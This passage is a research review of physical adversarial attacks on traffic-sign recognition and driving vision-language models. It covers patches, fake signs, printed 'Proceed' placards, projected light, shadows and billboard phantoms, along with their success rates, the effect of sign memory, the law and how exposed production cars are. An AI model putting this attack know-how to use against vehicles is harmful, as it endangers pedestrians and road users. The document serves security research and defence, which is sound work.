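The Irvine group tested commercially available cars in a second study, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which they presented in February 2025. They borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024. They name five candidates, from Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai, but don't say which four they used. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed limits, and one both.

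The team had no access to the cars' software. They made patches for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed-limit sign using three attack methods, RP2, SIB and FTE, each optimised on two open detectors. Testing these six versions on five recognition functions across the four cars gave 30 combinations. They drove past each sign three times, at 5 mph, on an empty rooftop car park in sunshine. A hiding attack counted as a success if the car's display didn't show the sign when the driver would need it.

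The attacks succeeded in all three runs for two of the 30 combinations and failed in every run for the other 28, an overall success rate of 6.67%. Both successful combinations were against the stop-sign function of the car that recognised both types of sign. Two of the six patterns defeated that function, one RP2 and one SIB.

The success rates in the original papers did not predict these results. Those papers reported that their attacks transferred to unfamiliar models 51.6% of the time on average. FTE had the highest rate, 89.8%, and its paper also reported fooling a commercial car, but it failed in every run here. RP2, which had the lowest rate at 18.9%, was one of the two attacks that worked.

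With only three runs per combination, the result for any one combination is uncertain. By the Wilson formula, three failures in three runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to 56%. But if many of the 28 combinations had rates that high, it would be very unlikely for all 84 runs to fail.

The low speed probably made the attacks look weaker. A car 50 m from the sign takes about 22 seconds to reach it at 5 mph, but less than four seconds at 30 mph, so the camera had about six times as many chances to detect the sign. The tests also checked only what the car displayed to the driver, so they don't show whether an automated car would have stopped.

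### Signs that a car remembers

Wang and colleagues investigated why the attacks failed so often and found that most of the cars kept signs in memory for much longer than a tracker would. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds and took the sign away. After 20 to 60 seconds, they drove past the spot where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory every time. They displayed a speed limit as they passed the spot, and they kept a stop sign warning on until they passed it.

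A tracker usually drops an object within about three seconds of losing sight of it. These cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location, however long that took, which the team calls spatial memorisation. One successful detection can therefore defeat an attack that hides the sign for the rest of the approach.

| Car and function | Attacks that worked | Remembered the sign for 60 seconds |
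|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 0 of 6 | No |
| Car 2, stop sign | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 2, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 3, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 4, speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The team suggests that this memory is a major reason for the low success rate, but the results for individual cars support this only weakly. The attacks fooled only one car, which had the memory, and the one car without it resisted all six patterns. Many of the patterns may have failed to transfer to the cars' detectors, in which case memory made no difference.

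#### The car that misread speed limits in 2019

An earlier test on a real car had a much higher success rate. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at the automotive supplier Harman altered speed-limit signs so that the car would read a different number. They drove one car around a test track at 30 to 70 km/h and recorded its sign reader's output from the car's internal network. About 40% of the altered signs fooled the sign reader, and those signs did so on almost every lap.

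The team chose these signs from about 1,500 designs. They displayed the designs on a television, photographed them from various angles at 7 to 15 m, and ran the photographs through a classifier that they hadn't used to create the designs. They kept about 100 that fooled this classifier in more than 90% of views, then chose a smaller set by hand for printing. The Irvine tests used one pattern for each combination of attack, surrogate and sign.

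The two studies also count a missed sign in opposite ways. If the car displayed nothing, the Irvine team counted the attack as a success, while Morgulis and colleagues counted it as a failure because they considered ignoring altered signs a valid way for a car to deal with them. They did count it as a success when a sign froze the sign reader, which happened with some signs and lasted about a minute.

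Memory also affects a misread sign differently from a hidden one. As the Irvine team points out, if a car keeps its first reading, the attack has to work while the sign is still far away. If later readings replace earlier ones, the result depends on the last reading before the car passes a speed-limit sign. The Harman test doesn't show which rule the car used or whether it would have changed speed.

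### Why it is easier to fake a sign than to hide one

Suppose that a system has $n$ chances to recognise a sign, that the attack fools it with probability $p$ each time, and that each chance is independent of the others. If the system remembers anything it detects once, a hiding attack has to work every time, while a fake sign has to work only once:

$$P_{\text{hide}}=p^n,\qquad P_{\text{fake}}=1-(1-p)^n$$

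At 30 mph, a car takes about 2.2 seconds to go from 45 m to 15 m away from the sign, where it has to start braking hard. In that time, a system that makes two decisions a second has four chances to recognise the sign, and one that makes ten a second has 22.

| Success at each decision | Hides a sign, 4 decisions | Hides a sign, 22 decisions | Fakes a sign, 4 decisions | Fakes a sign, 22 decisions |
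|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | Almost 0% | 34% | 90% |
| 50% | 6% | Almost 0% | 94% | Almost 100% |
| 80% | 41% | 0.7% | 99.8% | Almost 100% |
| 95% | 81% | 32% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

An attack that hides a sign on 80% of decisions keeps it hidden throughout 41% of approaches if the system makes four decisions per approach, but throughout 0.7% if it makes 22. A fake sign that works on 10% of decisions would fool the 22-decision system at least once on about 90% of approaches.

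Wang and colleagues used the same reasoning to recalculate the success of published attacks. Their formula for hiding attacks allows the success rate to change with distance:

$$\text{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(f_{\text{HA}}^{\,i}\big)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of stretches of road, and $f_{\text{HA}}^{\,i}$ is the share of frames in stretch $i$ in which the attack hides the sign. The car can detect the sign over a distance $d$, travels at speed $v$ and needs time $t$ to memorise the sign. It therefore has $d/(vt)$ chances to do so, and the exponent divides these equally among the stretches.

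With full access to the detector, RP2 hid the sign in 57% of frames but scored 6.6% on this measure. The corresponding figures were 48% and 5.2% for FTE, and 87% and 45% for SIB. SIB can also make a stop sign appear where there is none. Frame by frame, that version worked about a third as often as the hiding version, but with memory included it succeeded 88% of the time.

The formula describes a dashboard display better than braking because it counts every stretch from 30 m down to zero. RP2 was weakest between 5 and 10 m, where it hid the sign in 10% of frames. A car that detected the sign at that distance would still display it, but at 30 mph it could no longer stop at the line.

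Unlike this kind of memory, a tracker needs more than one detection to start. With Apollo's settings, it starts after four detections in a row and drops the object after six misses in a row. If an attack hides the sign with probability 0.8 in each frame, the chance of detecting it in any given four frames in a row is only 0.16%, so the tracker may never start. A fake sign also has to be detected in four frames in a row, so requiring confirmation protects against fake signs but makes real ones easier to hide.

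If the tracker is already following the sign, the attack has to make it drop the sign before the braking point. With $p=0.8$, there is a 26% chance that the last six frames before that point are all misses. Another setting in the 2023 study requires 40 misses in a row, which would happen about once in 7,500 approaches.

#### When errors come in runs

All of these calculations assume independent errors, but successive frames show nearly the same sign from nearly the same position in the same light. A pattern that fools the system in one frame is therefore likely to fool it in the next.

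Suppose that a pattern works 99% of the time on half of all drives, when the light suits it, and 61% of the time on the other half. Its average success rate is still 80%, but it hides the sign for all 22 decisions on about 40% of drives, compared with 0.7% if the decisions were independent. If the pattern instead worked either throughout a drive or not at all, it would hide the sign on 80% of drives, however many decisions the system made. A fake sign would also succeed on 80% of drives, so the asymmetry between hiding a sign and faking one would disappear.

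Even if its results are correlated across frames, an attack can't hide a sign for a whole approach more often than it hides it at the distance where it works least often. In the 2023 road measurements, SIB hid the sign from YOLOv3 in fewer than 10% of frames between 15 and 20 m. Against a system with memory, it could therefore hide the sign for the whole approach less than 10% of the time.

The tests on real cars suggest that results are strongly correlated. In the commercial tests, each combination either worked or failed in all three trials, and the two that worked kept the sign hidden throughout a slow approach. The Harman signs gave the same result on almost every lap.

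There is some evidence that errors are correlated across frames in driving VLMs too. In Fernandez and colleagues' simulated bus-shelter and billboard tests, Dolphins gave the unsafe advice in 76% of frames, and 80% of its drives had at least five wrong answers in a row. If errors were independent, only about 56% of ten-frame drives would contain a run that long. Distance explains part of the clustering, because the patches worked best between 10 and 25 m and failed beyond 30 m and within 5 m. The errors lasted six to eight frames on average, or at least three seconds at half a second per frame, so the team concludes that requiring three to five frames to agree would not stop these attacks.

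### What may be different in a driving VLM

The evidence on tracking and sign memory comes from systems that detect objects and pass them to other software. How far it applies to driving VLMs must mostly be inferred.

A large model may make fewer decisions per second, which helps an attacker who wants to hide something. At two decisions a second, the calculation above gives 41% instead of 0.7%. Each wrong decision also lasts longer. But a fake object that rarely works has fewer chances to succeed. If a production system pairs a slow VLM with a faster model, the number of chances depends on which model makes the decision under attack.

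Models that keep past frames have a kind of memory, though it may not work like the sign memory in commercial cars. LMDrive's tokens from earlier frames might preserve evidence of a pedestrian after a patch comes into view, but they might also preserve the patch's effect after the car has passed it. In tests by Fernandez and colleagues, errors lasted longest in LeapVAD, and they attribute this to its memory bank of earlier examples. But errors in OmniDrive, which they describe as processing each frame independently, lasted nearly as long, probably because the patch was still in view.

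A sign-recognition system has a rule for what a stop sign requires and stops applying it once the car has passed the sign. If a VLM treats the words on a placard as a standing instruction, it may have no rule for when the instruction ends. One successful reading could affect many later decisions, and a printed-text attack would then behave like a fake sign. If the model instead processes each frame independently, a placard with the word "Proceed" in front of a pedestrian has to work at every decision until the car can no longer stop, which makes it more like a hiding attack. CHAI's driving tests used separate images, so they can't show which case applies.

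A planner with its own view of the road could overrule the VLM in either case. But an end-to-end model has no separate tracker to keep a record of the pedestrian, and a controller that only follows the model's waypoints will follow a bad path as accurately as a good one.

#### Closed-loop tests from 2026

A few recent studies give more direct evidence by letting a driving VLM's output control a simulated car. However, the attack in these studies usually doesn't come from an object on the street.

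Teymoorianfard and colleagues tested whether a change in a model's stated reasoning leads to a change in its driving. They corrupted the Alpamayo models' text input with scrambled words, altered capitalisation and typing errors. In 89% of cases in tests on recorded scenes, this changed Alpamayo 1's account of how the car related to the key object. In those cases, the planned path led to a collision slightly less often than with clean text. When the corruption moved the planned path, which happened in 34% of cases, the collision rate rose by about 6 percentage points, to 16%.

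A wrong explanation is therefore weak evidence of a wrong manoeuvre, at least for this model. The path also sometimes changed a lot while the explanation stayed much the same. Most of the success rates for driving VLMs in earlier sections are based on what the models wrote.

In closed-loop simulation, the corrupted text pushed Alpamayo 1 off course in 72% of 50 scenes and Alpamayo 1.5 in 48%. On recorded scenes, the rates were 34% and 12%, even though the attacker there could try many corruptions and needed only one to work. The higher rates in simulation suggest that small errors build up as the car moves, but the results aren't directly comparable, because the recorded-scene test compares planned paths while the simulation test looks for a sustained deviation in the car's actual positions.

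*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an attack on the camera images of SimLingo, a driving VLM. The attack altered only one frame in ten, on ten routes in the CARLA simulator. If each driving decision were independent of earlier ones, the nine clean frames between attacks should have let the car recover.

| Attack on SimLingo | Route completed | Off-road rate | Collisions per route | Routes on which the car got stuck |
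|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Noise computed in one step | 42% | 15% | 2.7 | 70% |
| PGD noise | 23% | 16% | 2.4 | 70% |
| Flow-matching attack | 17% | 40% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Colour changes | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100% |

Under the flow-matching attack, the car didn't recover and kept moving farther from its planned route until it was more than 10 m away. This is good evidence that occasional errors can accumulate in a driving VLM, especially since SimLingo completed every route when it wasn't attacked, which LMDrive did not do in CAD's simulator test.

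A low completion rate doesn't always mean dangerous driving. The colour changes reduced the rate to zero because the car never moved, so the car didn't hit anything. On a busy road, stopping without cause could still lead to a crash, but that is a different risk from steering off the road.

The flow-matching attack also needed access to the model's image encoder and took almost seven seconds to compute each altered frame. The researchers suggest printing such patterns on billboards, but didn't test this. Every change in the table was digital, so the results show what happens after an error enters the model, not how often a printed object could cause one.

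Sun and colleagues' JackZebra also diverted SimLingo in simulation, and it comes closer to a physical attack. But it uses a screen on the vehicle ahead, which stays in front of the camera and changes what it displays as the car moves. A poster's image is fixed, and the car passes it within seconds.

In their October 2026 review of earlier attacks, Bin Jahlan and colleagues describe the evidence on changes over time, attacker access and end-to-end control as fragmented. For a fixed object in front of a driving VLM, the most direct evidence is still CAD's 36 runs with two small robots. Fernandez and colleagues used a fixed patch at road speeds, but they counted unsafe advice, not crashes. If they reran their simulation with the model controlling the car, they could measure how often the advice makes the car hit the pedestrian or the barrier.

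## What does it take to place an attack on a public road?

To place an attack on a public road, an attacker needs a surface that faces the camera for long enough, access to that surface, and an object that nobody removes before the target car arrives. Researchers using a simulator avoid these constraints because they can put a patch wherever it works best and leave it there.

### The carriers compared

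Official signs face oncoming traffic, and a car's software already looks for them. For *Rogue Signs* (2018), researchers printed altered signs 30 inches (76 cm) square, fixed them to a pole and drove towards them from about 80 feet (24 m) away at 10 mph. In about 96% of the frames where a conventional recognition system found the sign, it classified the sign as the attacker intended. The rate was 57% for a logo altered to pass for a sign. Each approach took about 5.5 seconds, but would have taken only 1.8 seconds at 30 mph.

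Advertising space is bigger, and anyone can rent it if the owner accepts the design. Fernandez and colleagues chose a bus shelter and a billboard because their attacker then adds no new object to the street, and only has to print a poster or break into a digital display. But the owner has already fixed the position and angle of the space. *DeepBillboard* (2018) points out that the attacker also can't control the speed of passing traffic, so its billboards, made for networks that compute a steering angle, had to work over a whole sequence of views.

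The back of a vehicle directly faces the car behind and stays in view for as long as that car follows. Nassi, Shams and colleagues (2022), in *bAdvertisement*, imagined an attacker who breaks into a printing firm's computer and alters an advert. They changed a 35 to a 30 in a lottery advert, stuck the print on the back of a car and followed it in a closed car park. A Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on camera that warns the driver, displayed a 30 km/h limit. It also displayed a 50 km/h limit because of another number in the advert that the team hadn't changed, so an unaltered advert could apparently have fooled the device too.

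A pedestrian can wear an attack, but a T-shirt may be too small for it to work. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) put a pattern disguised as a red flower on simulated pedestrians to make a conventional driving agent stop for a sign that wasn't there. A single pedestrian never stopped the car in ten runs, but the attack worked when the team enlarged the pedestrian until the pattern was as big as a stop sign. They then split the pattern between two pedestrians, one slightly behind the other, so that the halves lined up from the camera's position. The pair had no effect when standing still, but stopped the car in up to half the runs when walking along with it. Real attackers would have to match the speed of a slow car and stay lined up for a camera whose view they can't see. A placard like those in CHAI can be larger than a shirt, and the person holding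 it can turn it towards the car.

An attack on the road surface needs by far the largest object, because the camera sees the road at a very shallow angle. From a camera 1.3 m above the ground, a metre of road 20 m ahead looks only as tall as an upright 6.5 cm strip at the same distance. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) tested patches 5.4 m wide, made to look like dirt, against OpenPilot's lane-centring function by pasting them into recorded drives. Patches 12 m long steered the simulated car out of its lane in 66% of cases, and patches 36 m long did so in all cases. An attacker would have to lay a patch this size in a traffic lane.

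Projected light leaves no physical trace. In *SLAP* (2020), a projector about 2 m from a stop sign hid it from conventional recognition models while a car approached at 10–15 km/h shortly before sunset. The attack succeeded in all frames against two classifiers and in over 77% against two detectors. But it fails in daylight. Against one of the classifiers, success fell from almost 100% at 120 lux, the light level of the road test, to 57% at 300 lux and 13% at 600. The team calculated that a $3,200 projector could work from 7.5 m away and a $44,379 one from 13 m. For *MobilBye* (2019), researchers mounted a projector on a drone, and a Mobileye device in a car driving through a town detected a 90 km/h limit where the real one was 30.

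| Carrier | Size in the tests | Time in view | Angle to the camera | Access and cost | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official sign, or a copy on a pole | 0.76 m square | 5.5 s at 10 mph, 1.8 s at 30 mph | Faces traffic | Within reach of the pavement; a large print | Someone has to return for it |
| Bus shelter or billboard | 1–2 m² | 3.6 s at 30 km/h, 3.4 s at 85 km/h | Fixed by the owner | Rent, or a break-in to a display or printing firm | Instant on a screen, slow on paper |
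| Person with a placard or shirt | From half a T-shirt pattern upwards | As long as the person stays in view | Adjustable | Anyone on the pavement; a small print | Instant |
| Another vehicle | An advert or screen on the back | As long as the victim follows | Faces the car behind | A vehicle and a driver | The vehicle drives away |
| Road surface | 5.4 m by 12–36 m | About 3 s at 45 km/h for 36 m | Very shallow | Work in a traffic lane; a very large print | Slow |
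| Projected light | The sign itself | About 3–4 s at 10–15 km/h | Same as the sign | $3,200 to $44,379, and dim light | Instant |

### Strength against concealment

According to *The Outline of Deception* (2025), the content, size and position that make a patch on a traffic sign effective also make it conspicuous. Distance makes this worse, because an object that has to work from twice as far away needs four times the area.

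The fake signs in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) come closest to avoiding the trade-off. They were designed with an image generator so that detectors classify them as signs but most people don't. Two production cars displayed the nonexistent sign in 97% of test drives. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought a picture of the fake stop sign contained a real one, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. But only 41% thought they might come across such an object in daily life, so it looked odd to most people.

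A second survey, of 100 people, showed why this was possible. With the word "STOP" removed, people recognised the design as a stop sign in 19% of images, whereas the detector still recognised it in 82%. People relied mainly on the word, whereas the detector relied on shape and colour. An attacker who uses text against a driving VLM can't exploit that difference, because the model has to read the same words as a passer-by. People may even read them more easily. In the earlier tests of printed text, volunteers still found text legible when it was too small to mislead Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

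Burbano and colleagues suggest that a sign in another language would be less conspicuous in an English-speaking area, and GPT-4o followed their Chinese and Spanish signs. They didn't ask people whether they would notice such signs or find them suspicious. The idea may hold on a street that already has shop signs in several languages, but elsewhere the unfamiliar script could draw attention. The team acknowledges that people who speak the language can still read the sign.

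Drivers' reactions have been studied more, with very different results. *Dirty Road Can Attack* surveyed 100 people and found that fewer than 25% would have taken over the steering before the patch took effect, even with the most visible patch. In a small study for *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023), 80% of participants would have taken control after seeing a physical patch. Much of the difference may be because the patch in the first study looked like dirt on a road, which drivers see every day.

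Shadows seem to be the hardest to notice. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) used sunlight through slots in a panel to cast bright stripes that looked like lane markings. Viewers of simulated clear-day drives raised no alarm in 80% of trials with the stripes, compared with 86% of trials without them. In a test on a closed site, the stripes led a Honda Civic running OpenPilot into cardboard barriers. The materials cost under $250, but the panel was 12.5 m long, and the researchers say that only the stripes are inconspicuous, not the structure that casts them.

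All these people judged pictures or videos from a driver's or viewer's position, and none of the objects was made to attack a driving VLM. A shopkeeper who passes the same strange poster every day has much longer to wonder about it than they did.

### Reaching the right car at the right moment

A wrong decision is usually harmless on an empty road. For "proceed" to hurt someone, a person has to be on the crossing, and for an unnecessary stop to cause a crash, another vehicle has to be close behind. The expected number of dangerous events per day at one fixed object is roughly

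$$E = T\,q\,r\,p$$

where $T$ is the number of vehicles that pass each day, $q$ the share that run a vulnerable model, $r$ the share of approaches in which the wrong action would be dangerous, and $p$ the chance that the attack works.

Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass each day, one in 1,000 runs the model, someone is on the crossing in 5% of approaches, and the attack works half the time. The attack would then cause one dangerous event every four days on average. In those four days, about 40,000 vehicles pass the object, and nearly all of them have human drivers who might report it. The vulnerable cars also make harmless mistakes there, which could alert the operator. An attacker who wants to hit one particular car can't rely on chance.

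Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *TPatch*, tried to solve this with a patch that stays harmless until the attacker activates it. The attacker aims ultrasound at the motion sensors that stabilise the victim's camera, which blurs the image in a particular way, and the patch works only with that blur. In outdoor tests with a real vehicle, the best success rates over 150 consecutive frames were 100% for hiding an object and 86.4% for making a nonexistent one appear. The attacker needs to know the camera model and place the sound source on the victim's car, in a following vehicle or beside the road. *SwitchPatch* (2025) cites the cost of the sound equipment and uses coloured light as the trigger instead, but someone still has to aim the light at the right moment.

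Digital billboards allow very short attacks. In Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues' *Phantom of the ADAS*, a stop sign that appeared in a billboard advert for 125 milliseconds made a Tesla on Autopilot stop in the middle of the road. Few human drivers would notice an image that brief. The attacker can also choose when to show it, if they can see the victim approaching.

A person with a placard has the same control and needs no equipment, but has to stand in front of the victim's cameras. CHAI's threat model also includes a removable display whose message the attacker deletes afterwards. Mobileye told Ismail (2026), for *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, that its system gives less weight to a new sign if shared data show that other cars didn't follow it. This is another disadvantage of leaving a sign up, because such data would accumulate over the several days a poster was in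 place, but there would be none yet about a placard that someone had just raised.

### What the law covers

Two sections of California's Vehicle Code apply most directly. Section 21464 forbids anyone without lawful authority to deface, remove or attach anything to an official traffic control device. The ban covers a sticker on a stop sign but not a poster on a private wall.

Section 21465 covers some of the rest by prohibiting unofficial signs and markings on or in view of a highway if they imitate official ones, hide them or attempt to direct traffic. The ban also applies on private land, so a "Turn left" placard in a front garden would probably be illegal if drivers could see it. The shadow study says its panel is in a "legal gray zone" because it stands on the attacker's own property. That is doubtful in California because the stripes imitate lane markings, though a lawyer could argue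 that a shadow is not a marking.

The section less clearly covers an optimised pattern that looks like abstract art. It doesn't look like a traffic sign to people, and it directs traffic only in the sense that some software reacts to it. A false statement such as "the road is clear" is also a borderline case, because it contains no instruction.

In England and Wales, section 22A of the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to intentionally put anything on or over a road, whatever it looks like, or to interfere with a vehicle or traffic equipment, if a reasonable person would see the danger. Courts must also consider what the accused actually knew, so an attacker couldn't easily argue that nobody would expect a poster to be dangerous. But a poster beside the road is not on or over it, so a prosecutor might have to show that misleading a car's camera counts as interfering with the car.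 Anyone who deliberately causes a crash can also be prosecuted under ordinary criminal law, wherever the object stood.

The same laws restrict researchers. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) tested its stickers on Street View images because altering real signs may be illegal or dangerous. Morgulis and colleagues used a closed test range, and the *Dirty Road* team printed a road at 1:12 scale. Most of the physical evidence therefore comes from places where nobody was around to notice, report or remove the object.

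### Why not just knock the sign over?

Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, doubted that a real attacker would bother with an optimised pattern. Someone who wants cars to run a stop sign can knock it over, put a bag over it or cover it with a picture of another sign. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light, from any angle and against any model, while an optimised pattern may not transfer to the car's software. Signs also blow down in the wind, so engineers have to make a self-driving car safe when a sign is missing. A car that can handle a missing sign can also handle one that a pattern stops it from detecting.

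The best-known attacks on robotaxis support this view. In July 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised Waymo and Cruise cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. In June 2025, protesters in Los Angeles set several Waymo cars on fire. A cone costs a few dollars and keeps a car stationary, whereas PhysPatch's phantom stop sign has not stopped any vehicle. Covering a camera with tape or paint would be almost as simple as using a cone.

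But a machine-specific attack might do things that crude sabotage can't. A missing stop sign endangers every driver at the junction, so someone is likely to report it soon. An object that only software misreads doesn't affect human drivers and may stay up longer. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a subtler attack may be easier to deny and may remain usable for longer, although they found no realistic case that required an invisible attack. A pattern can also affect every passing car with the same weakness, whereas a cone stops only one car. By altering a file at a printing firm, an attacker could put a fake sign on every copy of an advert without visiting any of the sites.

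How hard the attack is to trace depends on the carrier. *Phantom of the ADAS* argues that projected and digital images leave no evidence at the scene and don't require the attacker to go there. That is plausible for a hacked billboard, though the victim's camera may have recorded the image. A poster stays where the attacker put it, and an optimised pattern would be harder to dismiss as accidental than damage to a sign, which a car could have caused. An attack that affects many cars is also easier to find, because an operator can see its vehicles repeating the same mistake at the same place.

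Gilmer and colleagues' objection is strongest for attacks that hide a sign or stop a car, which anyone can do by hand. It is weaker for printed text, because knocking over a sign doesn't make a car drive at people it has already detected. CHAI's "Proceed" sign led GPT-4o to choose to drive on while people were crossing in plain view, and a human driver would have ignored the sign.

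## How exposed are cars now on public roads, and what protects them?

No carmaker appears to use GPT-4o, the model that CHAI's signs misled, to drive its customers' cars. But by late 2026 several companies had put related models on public roads, in cars on sale and in robotaxis. The harm a misleading object could do depends partly on what the model does in each car.

### Which cars use vision-language models?

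XPENG, a Chinese carmaker, planned to start delivering its second-generation vision-language-action (VLA) model, VLA 2.0, to customers in late March 2026 (Monika, *XPENG to begin full-scale second-gen VLA push in late March*). Earlier VLA models describe the scene in words, reason in words and then choose an action. XPENG (2026) says VLA 2.0 goes straight from vision to action, which makes it faster. In November, XPENG (2026) presented a larger design that pairs VLA 2.0, a fast system that reacts to the road, with a slow system that uses vision and language to plan complex tasks. The design covers humanoid robots as well as cars, and the announcement doesn't specify which cars run the slow system. Drivers have to supervise VLA 2.0, but XPENG has also begun driverless robotaxi tests with passengers.

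Li Auto, another Chinese carmaker, probably has the most cars with such a model. It made its first VLA standard in two electric SUVs launched in the second half of 2025. Internet Info Agency's *Li Auto Launches Maha VLA 2.0 and OTA 8.6 on September 10* (2026) reports that on 10 September 2026 the company began sending version 2.0 to cars it had already delivered, covering nearly a million users. That is roughly half the 1.86 million cars it had delivered by the end of October (Li Auto, 2026). Li Auto's *INTERIM RESULTS ANNOUNCEMENT FOR THE SIX MONTHS ENDED JUNE 30, 2026* (2026) describes one model for perception, prediction and planning, with an encoder that takes in both camera images and lidar data.

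Nvidia's Alpamayo models reason about a scene before proposing a path. *First Nvidia AI-powered Mercedes self-driving car to hit roads in Q1* (Chea, 2026) reported plans to release them in the Mercedes-Benz CLA in the United States in early 2026, then in Europe and Asia. Response.jp's *自動運転AI「Alpamayo」を体験、考えて走るAIの実力…GTC 2026* (2026) describes a 40-minute ride in a CLA based on the production model. The car had a "Level 2++" system, which drives from start to destination while a human driver stays responsible. According to Potter's *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push*, Nvidia's robotaxi, van and truck projects in Europe were not yet full commercial services in October.

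Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers without a driver. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that pairs a fast encoder, which combines camera, lidar and radar data, with a driving VLM trained using Google's Gemini. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane is clear, the VLM can prompt the car to take another route. A third network uses the output of both to plan the car's path. The full-size models are too big for a car, so the cars run smaller models trained to imitate them. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the VLM's contributions "hints" and considers VLMs too slow for real-time control. A diagram that Waymo presented in 2026 shows that the system still uses language, including text prompts, text tokens and written reasons.

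Tesla is harder to classify because its announcement of version 15 of its supervised driving software calls it an "end-to-end driving network" and doesn't mention a language model. Tesla began sending this version to a first group of customers on 21 November, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026). The release notes, reprinted in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), list a new vision encoder trained on internet videos and better detection of road signs. The British company Wayve also trains one large network for the whole driving task, but it is unclear whether any car on sale used it by late 2026.

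| System | Where it was by late 2026 | Role of the vision-language part | Other sensors and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPENG VLA 2.0 | Customers' cars, supervised; driverless robotaxi tests | Vision straight to action; a separate slow system plans tasks | Older cars use seven cameras |
| Li Auto MACH VLA | Update for nearly a million users, driver assistance | One model perceives, reasons and plans | Lidar |
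| Nvidia Alpamayo in the Mercedes CLA | Planned for sale during 2026, supervised | Reasons about the scene and proposes a path | Radar; conventional software in parallel |
| Waymo | Driverless robotaxis | Hints about rare scenes | Lidar, radar, maps, separate check on each path |
| Tesla FSD v15 | First customers' cars, supervised | None mentioned at launch | Mainly cameras |

### How close are they to the models in the papers?

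The models that Fernandez and colleagues attacked use only cameras, so the car had nothing else to check their output against. Waymo's VLM has a much smaller role, and the CLA runs conventional software alongside the new model. Li Auto's design is closer to the research models, since one network handles most of the driving, but it also uses lidar.

Production models also have to be much faster. *XPENG Introduces TuringPAI, Bringing Second-Generation VLA Models to Orin-X Chips* (Sia, 2026) reports that an ordinary VLM with billions of parameters needs several seconds for a single run on Nvidia's Orin-X car chip. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 28 m in two seconds. XPENG therefore built a compact encoder that condenses seven camera views and several past frames, and prioritizes objects such as traffic lights, pedestrians and nearby vehicles over sky and background road. This might discard a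 patch on a distant wall but preserve one on the back of a van. XPENG trained the encoder to imitate a larger one of its own, and nobody has published how well a pattern made on CLIP transfers to either.

Frequent updates make an attacker's work harder. Li Auto announced version 2.5 of its model for November, two months after it began rolling out 2.0. It also adapted version 2.0 to different cars by distillation (training smaller models to imitate a larger one), so a pattern tuned on one Li Auto may have to transfer to a different version of the model to work on another. But a pattern that worked on all of them would make a very large number of cars vulnerable.

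Research and production overlap most in Alpamayo, since attackers can download some of its models too. NVIDIA also publishes training recipes so that carmakers can adapt the models to their own data, but carmakers can't assume that doing so will make the models resistant to attack. Burbano and colleagues, who tested CHAI on unmodified general-purpose models, expect that training on driving data will improve driving but won't add resistance unless the training includes attacks.

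As of 5 December 2026, no published study appears to have tested a physical attack on the driving VLM of a production car or robotaxi. The tests of commercial sign recognition used cars from 2023 and 2024, and the Alpamayo study corrupted only the text input. Companies may have run such tests privately. A low rate of known incidents is weak evidence of safety, because few people have had a reason to try such an attack.

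In most of these cars, the driver is the last protection. A supervising driver can override the car if it brakes for a phantom stop sign, but has little time to react if it accelerates or swerves. Robotaxi passengers can't override the car in either case.

### Maps, context and memory

A defence's test result means little if the attacker in the test didn't know about the defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented all thirteen published defences it examined, although the original papers had tried to test against attackers who adapted to the defence. Most of the protections in production cars have no published test against any attacker.

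A detailed map can protect a car from an attack that hides a sign. If the map shows a stop sign at a junction, the car can stop there even when the camera doesn't detect the sign. Waymo uses its maps as a "prior", or starting assumption, and the on-board computer checks for changes, such as a temporary stop sign.

The map is less help against a fake sign, because real signs also appear before anyone has mapped them. Bayes' rule shows why:

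$$\frac{P(\text{real}\mid\text{seen})}{P(\text{not real}\mid\text{seen})}=\frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{not real})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{seen}\mid\text{real})}{P(\text{seen}\mid\text{not real})}$$

Suppose that one junction in 10,000 has a stop sign missing from the map, that the camera recognises a real sign 99% of the time, and that it falsely reports one at one junction in 100,000. The odds that a reported but unmapped sign is real are then about 10 to 1, so the car should stop. An attacker exploits this reasoning, because the camera's false-alarm rate comes from ordinary streets and no longer applies where someone has put up a pattern designed to cause a false alarm.

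The newer systems rely less on maps. XPENG presents needing detailed maps less as an advantage, and the CLA in the press ride had no detailed maps. This lets a car drive in places that nobody has mapped in detail, but the car loses a source of information that a roadside object can't alter.

During the CLA ride, a company representative said that if a tree hides a stop sign, the car can still infer that it should stop from the word painted on the road, the shape of the lanes and the type of junction. If so, an attacker would have to hide several cues at once to make the car miss the stop. The representative gave no figures, and the demonstration did not include an attack.

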